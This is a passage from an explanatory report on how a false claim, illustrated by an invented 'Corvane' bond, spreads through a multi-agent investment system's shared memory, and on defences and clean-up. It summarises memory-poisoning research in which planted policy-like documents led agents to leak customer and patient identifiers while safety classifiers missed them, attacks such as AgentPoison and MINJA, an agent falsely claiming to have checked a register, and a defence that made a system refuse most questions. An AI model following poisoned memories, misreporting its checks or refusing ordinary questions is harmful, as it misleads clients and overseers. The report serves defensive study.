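The other common detector compares the answer with the retrieved text. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness (the retrieved text implies the answer) from factuality (the answer is correct). The adviser agent's letter is faithful to the note but false. This detector would catch an agent that read 3.9% and wrote 9%, but not one that read 9% and copied it.

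Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, combined such a check with other signals. Their software calculates a trust score

$$T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1-P)$$

where $F$ measures how strongly the retrieved texts support the answer, $C$ how well those texts agree with one another, and $P$ the estimated probability of poisoning. It accepts answers that score at least 0.5, and lowers the score further if $P$ is above 0.7.

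Suppose the Corvane letter matches the note and no other retrieved text contradicts it, so that $F$ and $C$ are both 1. When Giri and colleagues altered documents by swapping a name or a number, $P$ averaged about 0.32. With that value the letter would score

$$T = 0.4 + 0.35 + 0.25\times 0.68 = 0.92$$

which is a comfortable pass. The experiment gave similar results. Giri and colleagues altered 30% of the documents in a test collection and ran 50 questions against it, with Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers:

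| How the researchers altered the documents | Altered cases that the software caught |
|---|---|
| Added an instruction to the model | 100% |
| Added a contradicting statement | 53.3% |
| Added false qualifications | 20% |
| Swapped a name or number | 0% |
| A mixture of all four | 40% |

In the mixed test, comparing the answer with the text caught none of the altered cases on its own. Each row rests on only about 15 altered cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the order makes sense because an instruction looks out of place in a reference document, while a wrong yield looks like any other yield. The software's overall accuracy in the mixed test was 91%, but a program that trusted everything would have scored about 85%.

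Stricter rules catch more errors but reject most answers. Julka accepted an answer only if checks on the answer, the evidence and the search all passed. Only 7.7% of answers met this rule, and 91.9% of those were right, compared with 69.7% of all answers. The rule also benefited from cases like the Osireion, where the retrieved passages contradicted the answer, whereas in the Corvane case the note supports the answer.

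### When the checkers fail together

The firm might expect a group of agents to catch what one agent misses. Suppose three checkers each miss 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is

$$0.2^3 = 0.008$$

or 0.8%. If they always miss the same claims, it is 20%. Out of 1,000 false claims, 8 would get through in one case and 200 in the other, although each checker is equally good in both.

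Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between, for two checkers. If they miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two checkers each miss 20% of false claims, both miss the same claim 4% of the time when their errors are independent and 20% of the time when their errors coincide. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the written verdicts of 15 open models. At that correlation, both checkers would miss 8% of false claims, twice the rate for independent errors. In the worst case they report, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

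The usual remedy is to use models from different companies, but the evidence that they make different mistakes is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where chance would give 33%, and 42% on the other, where chance would give 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A model that judged other models' answers also overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

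Gorbett and colleagues also tested pairs of models from different families, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its text. With one reading method, mixing families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Studies of panels with more than two models point the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

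$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8\times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the number of effective votes above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 judges on tasks of this kind and found that they provided between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72% for majority verdicts overall. Unanimity is therefore some evidence that a verdict is right, but unanimous verdicts from independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. People also disagree on many of the items, which probably made the models look worse than they would on plain facts.

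*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on questions with definite answers. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Correlations between pairs of models' errors can underestimate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them. The rate predicted from pairwise correlations was a little over 2%. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, and a few of those could be due to faults in the answer key or the automatic marking.

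Agreement between models is still useful when their wrong answers vary widely. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues this for reasoning problems, and also identifies a "shared-error floor", the share of problems on which all the models give the same wrong answer, so no measure of agreement can detect the error.

In most of these studies, the models did not share a false document. The investment firm's agents do, which gives them another reason to make the same errors. If each agent accepts what it retrieves, their errors about Corvane will be almost perfectly correlated, whichever companies made their models.

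Contradictions can reveal some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues propose asking each checker about a claim and its opposite, since a checker that accepts both must be wrong about one. But this test misses the error in the Corvane note, because an agent that has read the note will consistently accept "the bond has a state guarantee" and reject "the bond has no state guarantee".

### Blaming the model

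Even when somebody notices that an agent has done something wrong, they may not suspect the store first. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Misattribution Gap*, using three agents that wrote company reports and shared a store of 90 genuine background documents. The researchers uploaded a document that looked like a compliance policy and led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that privacy rules forbid. They repeated this with 70 such documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records.

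The software saved the planted document without recording that it came from outside, so searches in later sessions returned it as if it were a genuine policy. The agents followed it, and the software saved their reports to the same store. In 59 of 65 cases, the main model's written reasoning cited the planted document as its authority. The safety software examined the stored documents and the finished reports, but not this reasoning.

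That software consisted of four classifiers, programs that label text as safe or unsafe. According to the paper's abstract, all four made zero detections at 510 checkpoints, the points where a classifier examines a document or a report. The detailed results, however, list 508 checkpoints, and only two classifiers detected nothing, Granite Guardian and AprielGuard, whose training covered memory poisoning. The other two flagged 20% and 30% of the final reports, and one of them also flagged 14% of the documents on upload.

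All four classifiers caught all ten test entries modelled on older attacks, including MINJA. They evidently recognise text that looks like an attack, but the planted documents looked like office policy. The researchers had designed these documents to pass the filters, so the zero detection rate reflects a difficult case rather than the average planted document.

Ahad and colleagues then gave 64 of the failures to three automated methods for finding the cause. The planted document was responsible every time:

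| Method's conclusion | Cases |
|---|---|
| Method 1: the model / the memory | 32 / 32 |
| Method 2: the model | 64 |
| Method 3: ambiguous | 64 |

The abstract's statement that the attribution system attributed all 64 failures to the model is therefore true of only one of the three methods. The methods were originally developed to identify which agent in a group caused a failure and when, not to choose between the model and the store.

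The practical danger is that a firm that blames the model may retrain or replace it without fixing the error, because the new model reads the same document. Ahad and colleagues offer a proof that no audit of the model alone can tell a poisoned store from a misbehaving model. Their test shows that this limit does not apply to an investigator who can also change the store.

The test removes one entry at a time, starting with the entries that searches return most often, and runs the agents again. If the violation disappears in at least two of three runs, the removed entry is the likely cause. The test found the planted document in 21 of 24 cases (87.5%) and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless cases. The 24 cases exclude one in which the violation did not recur reliably enough to test. In the three misses, one model kept writing patient identifiers after the document was removed.

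These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. They come from the sixth version of the experiment, after the researchers had changed the procedure and replaced one of the documents. Earlier versions found the cause in 76% to 84% of the 25 cases, compared with 84% in the final version, and two of the earlier versions raised a false alarm. The 25 cases also used only eight planted documents. All the agents ran on open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

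Write-back also makes the cause harder to find. By Thursday, the Corvane claim is in a research note, a client letter and a risk approval. If the investigator removes any one of them, the other two still support the recommendation, so a test that removes one entry at a time would find no cause. Trying every set of three in a store of 100 entries would take 161,700 removals. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with attacks that use several documents. If the firm had recorded which entry came from which, the search would be narrower.

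The test also can't start until somebody has confirmed that something is wrong. In this study, a reviewer could do that by checking whether a customer's number appeared in the report. Someone reading a letter that says 9% can't tell from the letter alone whether the figure is wrong.

### Waiting for the bond to pay

A programmer can run faulty code and watch it fail the same day. An investment claim is often about the future, so the event that would expose it may be months or years away. The delay depends on which part of the claim is false:

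| False claim | What could expose it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| The bond exists | The trading agent's order finds no such security | Days, if anyone tries to buy it on an ordinary market |
| It pays 9% | An interest payment is too small or never arrives | Often six months to a year |
| Its price is stable | The price falls | Unpredictable |
| The state guarantees it | The issuer fails and the state does not pay | Years, or never |

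A hallucinated bond could therefore be discovered fairly quickly if somebody places an order. A fraudster's bond may go undetected for longer, because the fraudster can pay the first "interest" out of later investors' deposits. Until those payments stop, the client's bank statement appears to confirm the note.

The false guarantee could last longest if the research agent attached it to a real bond. Suppose the issuer has a 2% chance of failing each year. The probability that it survives ten years is

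$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

so there is an 82% chance that nothing tests the guarantee in that time. Meanwhile, each year without a failure looks like good news about it. It is very weak evidence, because the issuer would probably have paid anyway. If a guaranteed bond always pays, each year of payments multiplies the odds that the guarantee is real by $1/0.98$, or about 1.02. After ten years, a 1% chance should have risen to only about 1.2%. An agent that records every payment as a successful recommendation would give it far more weight.

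The firm's agents keep working during the delay. If the adviser agent writes five letters a week that rely on the note, it will have written 130 by the time a half-yearly payment is due. Ahad and colleagues found that their planted documents took effect much faster. They tested 14 of the strongest documents over 20 sessions with four models, and in 64% of the pairs of document and model, every output they checked broke the rule by the fifth session.

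Even when the investment does badly, the loss may not reveal the error in the note. Prices fall for many reasons, and a client's gains on other holdings may offset the loss. The missed payment also appears in the client's account but not in the retrieval store, so the adviser agent can keep recommending the bond until someone links the missed payment to the note.

Researchers have hardly studied this delay in experiments with agents. The longest trading replay described above covered two months of prices, which is shorter than the time between interest payments on many bonds.

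## What prevents the false belief, and how is it removed once it has spread?

The Corvane claim is easiest to stop before the research agent saves its note, when there is one copy and nobody has relied on it. Each later defence has to deal with more copies. If all the defences fail, somebody has to find and withdraw every copy.

### Before the agent saves the note

A firm could require every saved claim to include a link to its source document, and have software open the document and look for the figure. The research agent has no document for the 9% yield, so the software would reject the note without needing a check on whether 9% is plausible. The rule would also block an analyst's own conclusions, which don't appear in any source document, and it wouldn't catch a fraudulent prospectus that states a 9% yield.

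Other filters examine the note's text. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports Forcepoint's advice to give each new memory a risk score, then reject it, quarantine it, ask the user about it or mark it as untrusted. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* covers an open-source filter whose author, Gudur, calls its rule-based detectors "a first layer". The filter also keeps a digital fingerprint of values that should never change, which reveals any later alteration but not whether the 9% was wrong from the start.

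*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested whether such a filter stops plain false statements. The test used Aegis, a memory system from Karunanidhi's own company, and 120 questions about long conversation histories. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges containing a wrong answer, such as 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. The filter blocked none of these 360 false memories, which made up 1.2% of the store and cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

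The same filter caught 83.2% of hidden instructions in another test, while flagging 3.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words. The 1.5% false-alarm rate in the abstract is for a version without a language model, which caught only 62%. But to detect a wrong number of playlists, the filter would need the right number, "at which point it would not need the memory", as Karunanidhi puts it.

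With quarantine, the research agent would save its note in a private area, and the note would enter the shared store only after a person or an outside database had confirmed it. This avoids the need to judge the text itself. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes MAPLE-Guard, which runs a check when a private entry becomes shared. OWASP recommends a second validation of AI-generated knowledge before it is used in critical decisions, but warns that this is as hard to scale as human oversight. If the firm's agents write 400 notes a day and each check takes three minutes, the checks take 20 hours a day, so the firm would probably have to limit quarantine to notes that state a yield, a guarantee or an issuer.

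### What a provenance label can do

*MemLineage* (2026) describes a store that gives each entry a cryptographically signed label recording its origin and links every agent-written memory to the entries it was based on. The links are necessary because a model's faithful summary of a false page reads just like its summary of a true one. Software can follow them to trace the risk-checking agent's claim, "state guarantee confirmed in firm records", back to the research note and find that no outside document supports the claim.

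A signature shows that nobody has tampered with the record, but the record can still be false. *MutMem* (2026), which also uses cryptography to protect memories, acknowledges that a store can correctly sign and keep a malicious passage.

Text can also gain a more trusted label without good reason as it moves through a system. According to Karunanidhi, Louck argues that an attacker can have an agent summarise an untrusted page, so that the content takes on the agent's own, more trusted label. Louck proposes permanently recording the text's origin when it first enters the store and raising its trust status only if it is corroborated. The risk approval would then still be labelled "unverified model output", however official its wording.

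A store of authentic records can still mislead an agent. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, changed which past experiences an agent kept, or the order in which it merged them into its memory, without falsifying any of them. Either change could lead the agent to make bad decisions. If the firm's store kept the records of three risky bonds that paid and dropped those of two that failed, every label could be correct and the adviser agent would still underestimate the risk of such bonds.

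Good record-keeping can also improve ordinary work. *MemGuard* (2026) stores a verifier's judgments with each memory, along with links between memories that conflict. It outperformed the best rival memory system in all 16 combinations of model and test, by 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on one set of web tasks and by 2.4 to 3.5 on terminal and software tasks. These tests show that stored judgments are useful when the verifier can assess the work, but a verifier that had only the Corvane note would have nothing to check it against.

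### When a search returns the note

Aegis uses its labels to rank search results. It adds a memory's similarity to the question, multiplied by a weight $w_s$, to its trust score, multiplied by a weight $w_t$. Internal memories have a trust score of 0.7 and untrusted ones a score of 0. With other things equal, an untrusted memory therefore outranks an internal one if its lead in similarity is greater than

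$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

Karunanidhi's false memories resembled the questions closely and had a lead of about 0.32. The default weights could offset a lead of only 0.175:

| Weights | Lead in similarity that trust can offset | Correct answers with false memories in the store |
|---|---|---|
| Trust ignored | 0 | 30.0% |
| $w_t = 0.15$, $w_s = 0.60$ (the default) | 0.175 | 31.7% |
| $w_t = 0.35$, $w_s = 0.45$ | 0.544 | 47.5% |

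The stronger setting helped by blocking nearly all untrusted text, even when it was correct. When Karunanidhi removed the false memories and labelled the memories containing the right answers as untrusted, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. Nearly all of the system's replies in that test were some form of "I don't know."

The labels might not separate good notes from bad ones at the investment firm. Aegis treats web pages, tool results and other agents' notes as untrusted, and these probably make up most of the firm's store. If the Corvane note and the notes competing with it all have a trust score of 0, the ranking depends on similarity again.

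Karunanidhi proposes a cap on the share of search results that untrusted text may fill, but has not built or tested one. A cap would leave room for trusted text without banning everything else. It would have to be below 20%, because the false memories filled only three of the 15 places in the undefended test. Even a cap of one place would admit the original Corvane note, and a single false text can be enough to mislead a model, so a cap would mainly protect against repetition.

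### Counting copies once

*Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a more precise remedy for repetition. The method groups records that derive from the same source into a family and passes at most one record per family to the model. If a verified correction arrives, the whole family is withheld from the model but kept in the store for audit. The software also tells the model to prefer verified evidence and checks its draft answer.

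The Corvane note, letter and approval would then count as one report, so the probability in the earlier calculation would stay at 4.8% instead of rising to 55.8%.

Li and colleagues tested four memory systems with 190 questions. The full method raised accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2% to 91.6% with Kimi K2.6. But most of the benefit depended on having the correct answer available. When the software grouped the records and excluded outdated ones but did not supply the verified correction, DeepSeek's accuracy was only 63.7%, lower than with no defence. In a separate test with missing or unreliable corrections, the method reduced accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%.

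The benchmark also supplied correct family labels, which a real store may lack. Without them, software has to infer which records belong together. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, looks for signs of coordination in the records' metadata instead of their wording. That could expose a fraudster who uses several accounts, but a single hallucination involves no coordination for this method to detect.

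*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) compares several defences against planted medical texts. A filter based on duplicates and the length of each text's vector missed 49.6% of them. Four of the eight scoring systems missed none, but the planted texts were easier to spot because they contained the target questions word for word. The Corvane note doesn't repeat a target question in this way.

### Answering from each document separately

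An older defence limits how much one document can influence the answer. *RobustRAG*, the system in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. If there are $k$ groups and $m$ false passages, at least $k-m$ answers come from groups with no false passage. For some questions, this makes it possible to prove that a few false passages can't change the result.

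Suppose a search returns ten passages about the real state bond, one of which wrongly gives its yield as 9%. If the software answers from each passage separately, it gets nine answers of 3.9% and one of 9%, so the right answer wins the vote. For the Corvane bond, the search returns the note and nine passages about other investments. The note produces an answer of 9%, and the other passages produce "I don't know". The result then depends on how the software treats "I don't know". If it ignores those answers, the false claim wins because 9% is the only answer left.

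The method also needs ten calls to the model instead of one, and it can work poorly when the answer requires facts from two passages. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists InstructRAG, TrustRAG and AstuteRAG alongside RobustRAG as defences that act while a system answers. It explains that they are needed because a defender can't control every write to the store and doesn't know which retrieved passage is false.

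Comparisons between such defences can mislead because a refusal usually counts as a successful defence. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports an example from a question-answering system for building rules. With a defence at the retrieval stage, 2.3% of attacks succeeded, and the system answered every question and got 85.7% of the attacked ones right. With all the defences on, no attacks succeeded, but the system answered only 20% of the questions and got 16.7% right. Refusing to buy an unknown bond is sensible, but an adviser agent that refused four out of five questions would be of little use.

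### Memory that checks itself

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to MemGuard, checks each of an agent's memories against the others. The agent retrieves several related memories and works out separately what each would lead it to do. If one line of reasoning differs sharply from the rest, the software drops the memory behind it and saves the faulty reasoning as a "lesson". Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and revises the plan if it resembles one.

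This could catch the Corvane note on its first day. Reasoning from the state bond's fact sheet and other sound records would suggest a yield near 4%, so the note's 9% would stand out. But a genuine bond with unusual terms could also stand out.

The ICML 2026 summary of *A-MemGuard* gives a reduction in attack success of over 95%. That figure matches the retrieval stage of the medical-records tests, where success fell from 100% to about 2%. Attacks still changed the agent's final action 36.2% of the time in two of the four medical set-ups, and 12.8% and 6.4% of the time in the others. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on ordinary medical requests fell from 83.0% to 71.3% in one set-up and from 76.6% to 75.1% in the other.

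Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, repeated the comparison with newer models. AgentPoison plants records directly, and MINJA leads the agent to write them. These are the attack success rates without a defence and with A-MemGuard:

| Attack and task | GPT-5.4-mini, no defence | GPT-5.4-mini, A-MemGuard | Claude Haiku 4.5, no defence | Claude Haiku 4.5, A-MemGuard |
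|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, eICU medical records | 100% | 65.2% | 62.5% | 11.8% |
| AgentPoison, MIMIC-III medical records | 100% | 12.1% | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| AgentPoison, general questions | 60.0% | 7.0% | 80.0% | 62.0% |
| MINJA, eICU medical records | 90.7% | 14.4% | 62.5% | 3.2% |
| MINJA, MIMIC-III medical records | 63.4% | 0% | 66.7% | 0% |
| MINJA, general questions | 90.8% | 68.6% | 45.6% | 0% |

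A-MemGuard reduced attack success in every row, but by very different amounts. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival system, DREAM. It adds slight random noise to each memory's vector, measures how the vector's similarity scores change, and gradually lowers the search weight of memories that look abnormal. DREAM did better in most of these tests and took about 178 seconds to answer ten questions, compared with 380 for A-MemGuard. However, none of its measurements depends on whether a memory is true, so a normally worded note about an invented bond might look normal to it.

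A-MemGuard relies on most related memories being accurate. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) reports that it stopped none of the attacks in a medical-records task, on any of three models, once the false records supported one another and outnumbered the accurate ones. Write-back can create the same situation at the investment firm without an attacker. After three weeks of letters and approvals, the agent's memories of Corvane all agree, so an accurate warning would be the outlier.

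### Why an outside check is different

Before an order goes out, ordinary software can look up the bond in an official register of securities. This differs from asking another language model because the register's contents don't depend on the research note. The likelihood ratio, introduced earlier for counting copies, makes the difference precise. Suppose a second model reads the note and confirms the claim 95% of the time, whether or not the bond exists. Its confirmation has a likelihood ratio of

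$$\frac{0.95}{0.95} = 1$$

and should change nobody's mind. Now suppose a register lists 98% of real bonds of this kind and, because of fraud or clerical errors, 0.1% of invented ones. If Corvane is missing from the register, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.999} \approx 0.02$$

A trading agent that wrongly treated three copies as independent reports would start by giving the claim a 55.8% probability. After the failed lookup in the register, that should fall to about 2.5%. All these rates are invented. A second model can help if it consults the register too, but then the evidence comes from the register. Outside checking was also the most effective part of Jamshidi's defence.

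A lookup would also have caught Claude's false statement about Binance, since the UK regulator publishes a list of the firms it authorises. But the software has to do the lookup itself, at an address the firm has fixed in advance. An agent that searches the web for a register may find a fraudster's copy, and its report that it has checked could be another hallucination.

The software should also match an identifier, not just a name. Most traded bonds have an ISIN, a 12-character code whose last digit is calculated from the other characters. A made-up code with a random last digit has a one in ten chance of passing that check, so the software should still look up the code.

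A register entry confirms that a security exists, and often who issued it and on what terms, but it may not reveal a false claim about that security. Suppose a real company bond pays 9% and the research agent invents a state guarantee for it. Software that checks only whether the bond exists would let the order through. The firm would also have to check the guarantee, in the prospectus or with the state.

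A live price can expose this kind of story. If comparable state bonds yield 3.9%, a ten-year bond that really paid 9% with the same guarantee would be worth, for each 100 of face value,

$$\frac{9\,(1-1.039^{-10})}{0.039} + \frac{100}{1.039^{10}} \approx 142$$

If the bond trades near 100, buyers evidently don't believe in the guarantee. They could be wrong, but the agent should explain the gap before it buys. Prices are a weaker check when traders have read the same false story, as they had during the 2013 hoax about the White House. An invented bond has no price, which is a good reason to stop the order.

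These checks also block genuine investments that no register or exchange lists, such as private loans. The argument for them is based on how they work rather than on trials with agents.

### Limits on money and human approval

A spending limit does nothing to correct a false belief, but it caps the loss. The limit has to cover all orders for a security together. If the adviser agent writes 130 letters and each leads to an order for $2,000, a limit of $2,000 per order allows

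$$130\times \$2{,}000 = \$260{,}000$$

A $10,000 limit across all clients for any unverified security stops the sixth order. The software should use the broker's records to count the orders, because an agent's own records may be wrong, as they were in *TradeTrap*. The limit also has to be stored where neither the agent nor its control panel can change it, or an attacker like the one who got into AIXBT's dashboard could raise it.

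Human approval can catch what the automatic checks miss, provided the reviewer sees more than the agents did. The client letter, the risk approval and the research note all repeat the same claim, so a reviewer who receives only those may well sign. The reviewer probably won't sign after also seeing that the register has no matching entry.

OWASP warns that attackers can overwhelm human reviewers and recommends automating low-risk decisions so that people can concentrate on high-risk ones. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each request can check 96 in an eight-hour day. A firm's first purchase of a security is a more obvious candidate for review than its hundredth purchase of a well-known fund.

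Software should enforce the approval, because telling agents to ask first worked poorly against false memories in Patlan and colleagues' tests. The survey of memory security describes a stricter design, PerMIT, in which a confirmation covers one exact value and one tool. Under PerMIT, a client's approval of $2,000 for the real state bond could not authorise a purchase of Corvane.

### Removing the claim from the store

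Suppose these preventive measures came too late or were never in place. Three weeks after the research agent saved its note, a compliance officer looks for the Corvane bond in the register and doesn't find it. The counts that follow are invented.

The officer first blocks every order for the bond and stops the agents from saving anything more about it, so that they don't add copies of the claim during the search. The officer also saves a snapshot of the store as evidence. OWASP recommends keeping such snapshots so that a firm can investigate and, if necessary, return to an earlier state. Going back three weeks would remove the Corvane claim, but it would also discard 900 sound entries that the agents have written since.

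Next, the officer looks for the first entry, which the timestamps suggest is the research agent's note. The officer can test whether suspect entries are producing the false claim by rerunning a client's question with and without groups of them. The note has no source, so the agent probably hallucinated the claim. If the note had linked to a prospectus, the firm would also have to block that page, or the research agent could read it again the next day.

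The officer then traces every entry derived from the note, both by searching for the bond's name and by following the links that agents saved with their work:

| Type of entry | Number in the store | Found by searching for "Corvane" | Found by following links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research note | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Client letters | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Risk approvals | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Summaries | 5 | 2 | 5 |
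| Letter template | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 20 |

Neither method finds every entry alone, but together they find all 22. A search for the name misses three summaries that mention only "the guaranteed 9% bond" and the template, which recommends "state-backed bonds paying 9%" to cautious clients. Following links misses two risk approvals because the agent saved them without recording what it had read.

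Deleting only the research note would leave 21 entries, and a search that returns three passages could still return the false claim in all three. The deletion could even make the claim look better supported. Before it, the records trace back to three apparent sources, the research note and the two unlinked approvals. All 12 letters have the note as their only parent, so if the store deletes the note and its links, each letter becomes an apparent source and the total rises from 3 to 14.

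A firm can use its search logs to estimate how many sessions it would protect by deleting the original note that contains a false claim. In the MemoryDojo tests, Yang and colleagues recorded whether each later session retrieved an original planted entry, one derived from it, or both. Suppose 40 sessions at the firm retrieved the Corvane claim, six from the original note alone, 14 from derived entries alone, and 20 from both. Deleting the note would have protected at most six sessions, because the other 34 retrieved derived entries.

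It is therefore safer to mark all 22 entries as withdrawn, exclude them from searches and keep them for audit with their links intact. The survey of memory security describes a similar feature in Zep Agent Skills. If somebody deletes a record that a saved skill depends on, the software withdraws the skill from search until someone repairs it. The officer can restore the sound parts of the 12 letters after removing the Corvane recommendation.

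The claim may also exist outside the store. The officer has to delete any undelivered messages between agents about the bond, and close every session in which an agent has already read the claim, because withdrawing an entry from the store doesn't remove it from a model's current input. A member of staff has to contact the 12 clients.

### Correcting the agents and testing again

Withdrawal leaves the store with no information about Corvane, which was the original problem, so the officer adds a correction. The officer also sends it directly to all four agents, the method that worked best against the 540 invented claims. The correction should be specific, unlike the general warning that stopped mind viruses: no bond called Corvane appears in the official register, the supposed 9% yield and state guarantee have no source, and the real state bond at 3.9% is unaffected.

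A correction should not have to compete with old copies of the answer it replaces. Li and colleagues stored an outdated answer, added a verified correction and then asked the question again. Accuracy was 98.4% when the store held only one copy of the old answer, but fell to between 64.2% and 68.4%, depending on the memory system, when six rounds of write-back had added more copies. Waiting did not help, because the old copies kept nearly the same share of the search results through 30 further searches.

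Agents should accept such a correction only through a channel that other agents and outsiders can't write to. Otherwise a fraudster could forge a notice about a genuine bond, or one that reinstates Corvane.

Finally, the officer tests the agents in new sessions, with questions about Corvane by name and about safe income in general. A few good answers are not enough. If an agent still recommends the bond with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent tests all miss the problem is

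$$(1-p)^n$$

A failure rate of 14% has a 5% chance of producing no failures in 20 tests, as does a failure rate of 1% in 300 tests. The officer should run some of the tests without the correction, since it could hide a copy of the false claim that the officer missed. In other tests, the officer should ask about the real state bond, in case the agents have learned to reject every bond with a guarantee. The officer should repeat the tests after the agents next summarise their private notes, because that could put a surviving copy back in the shared store.
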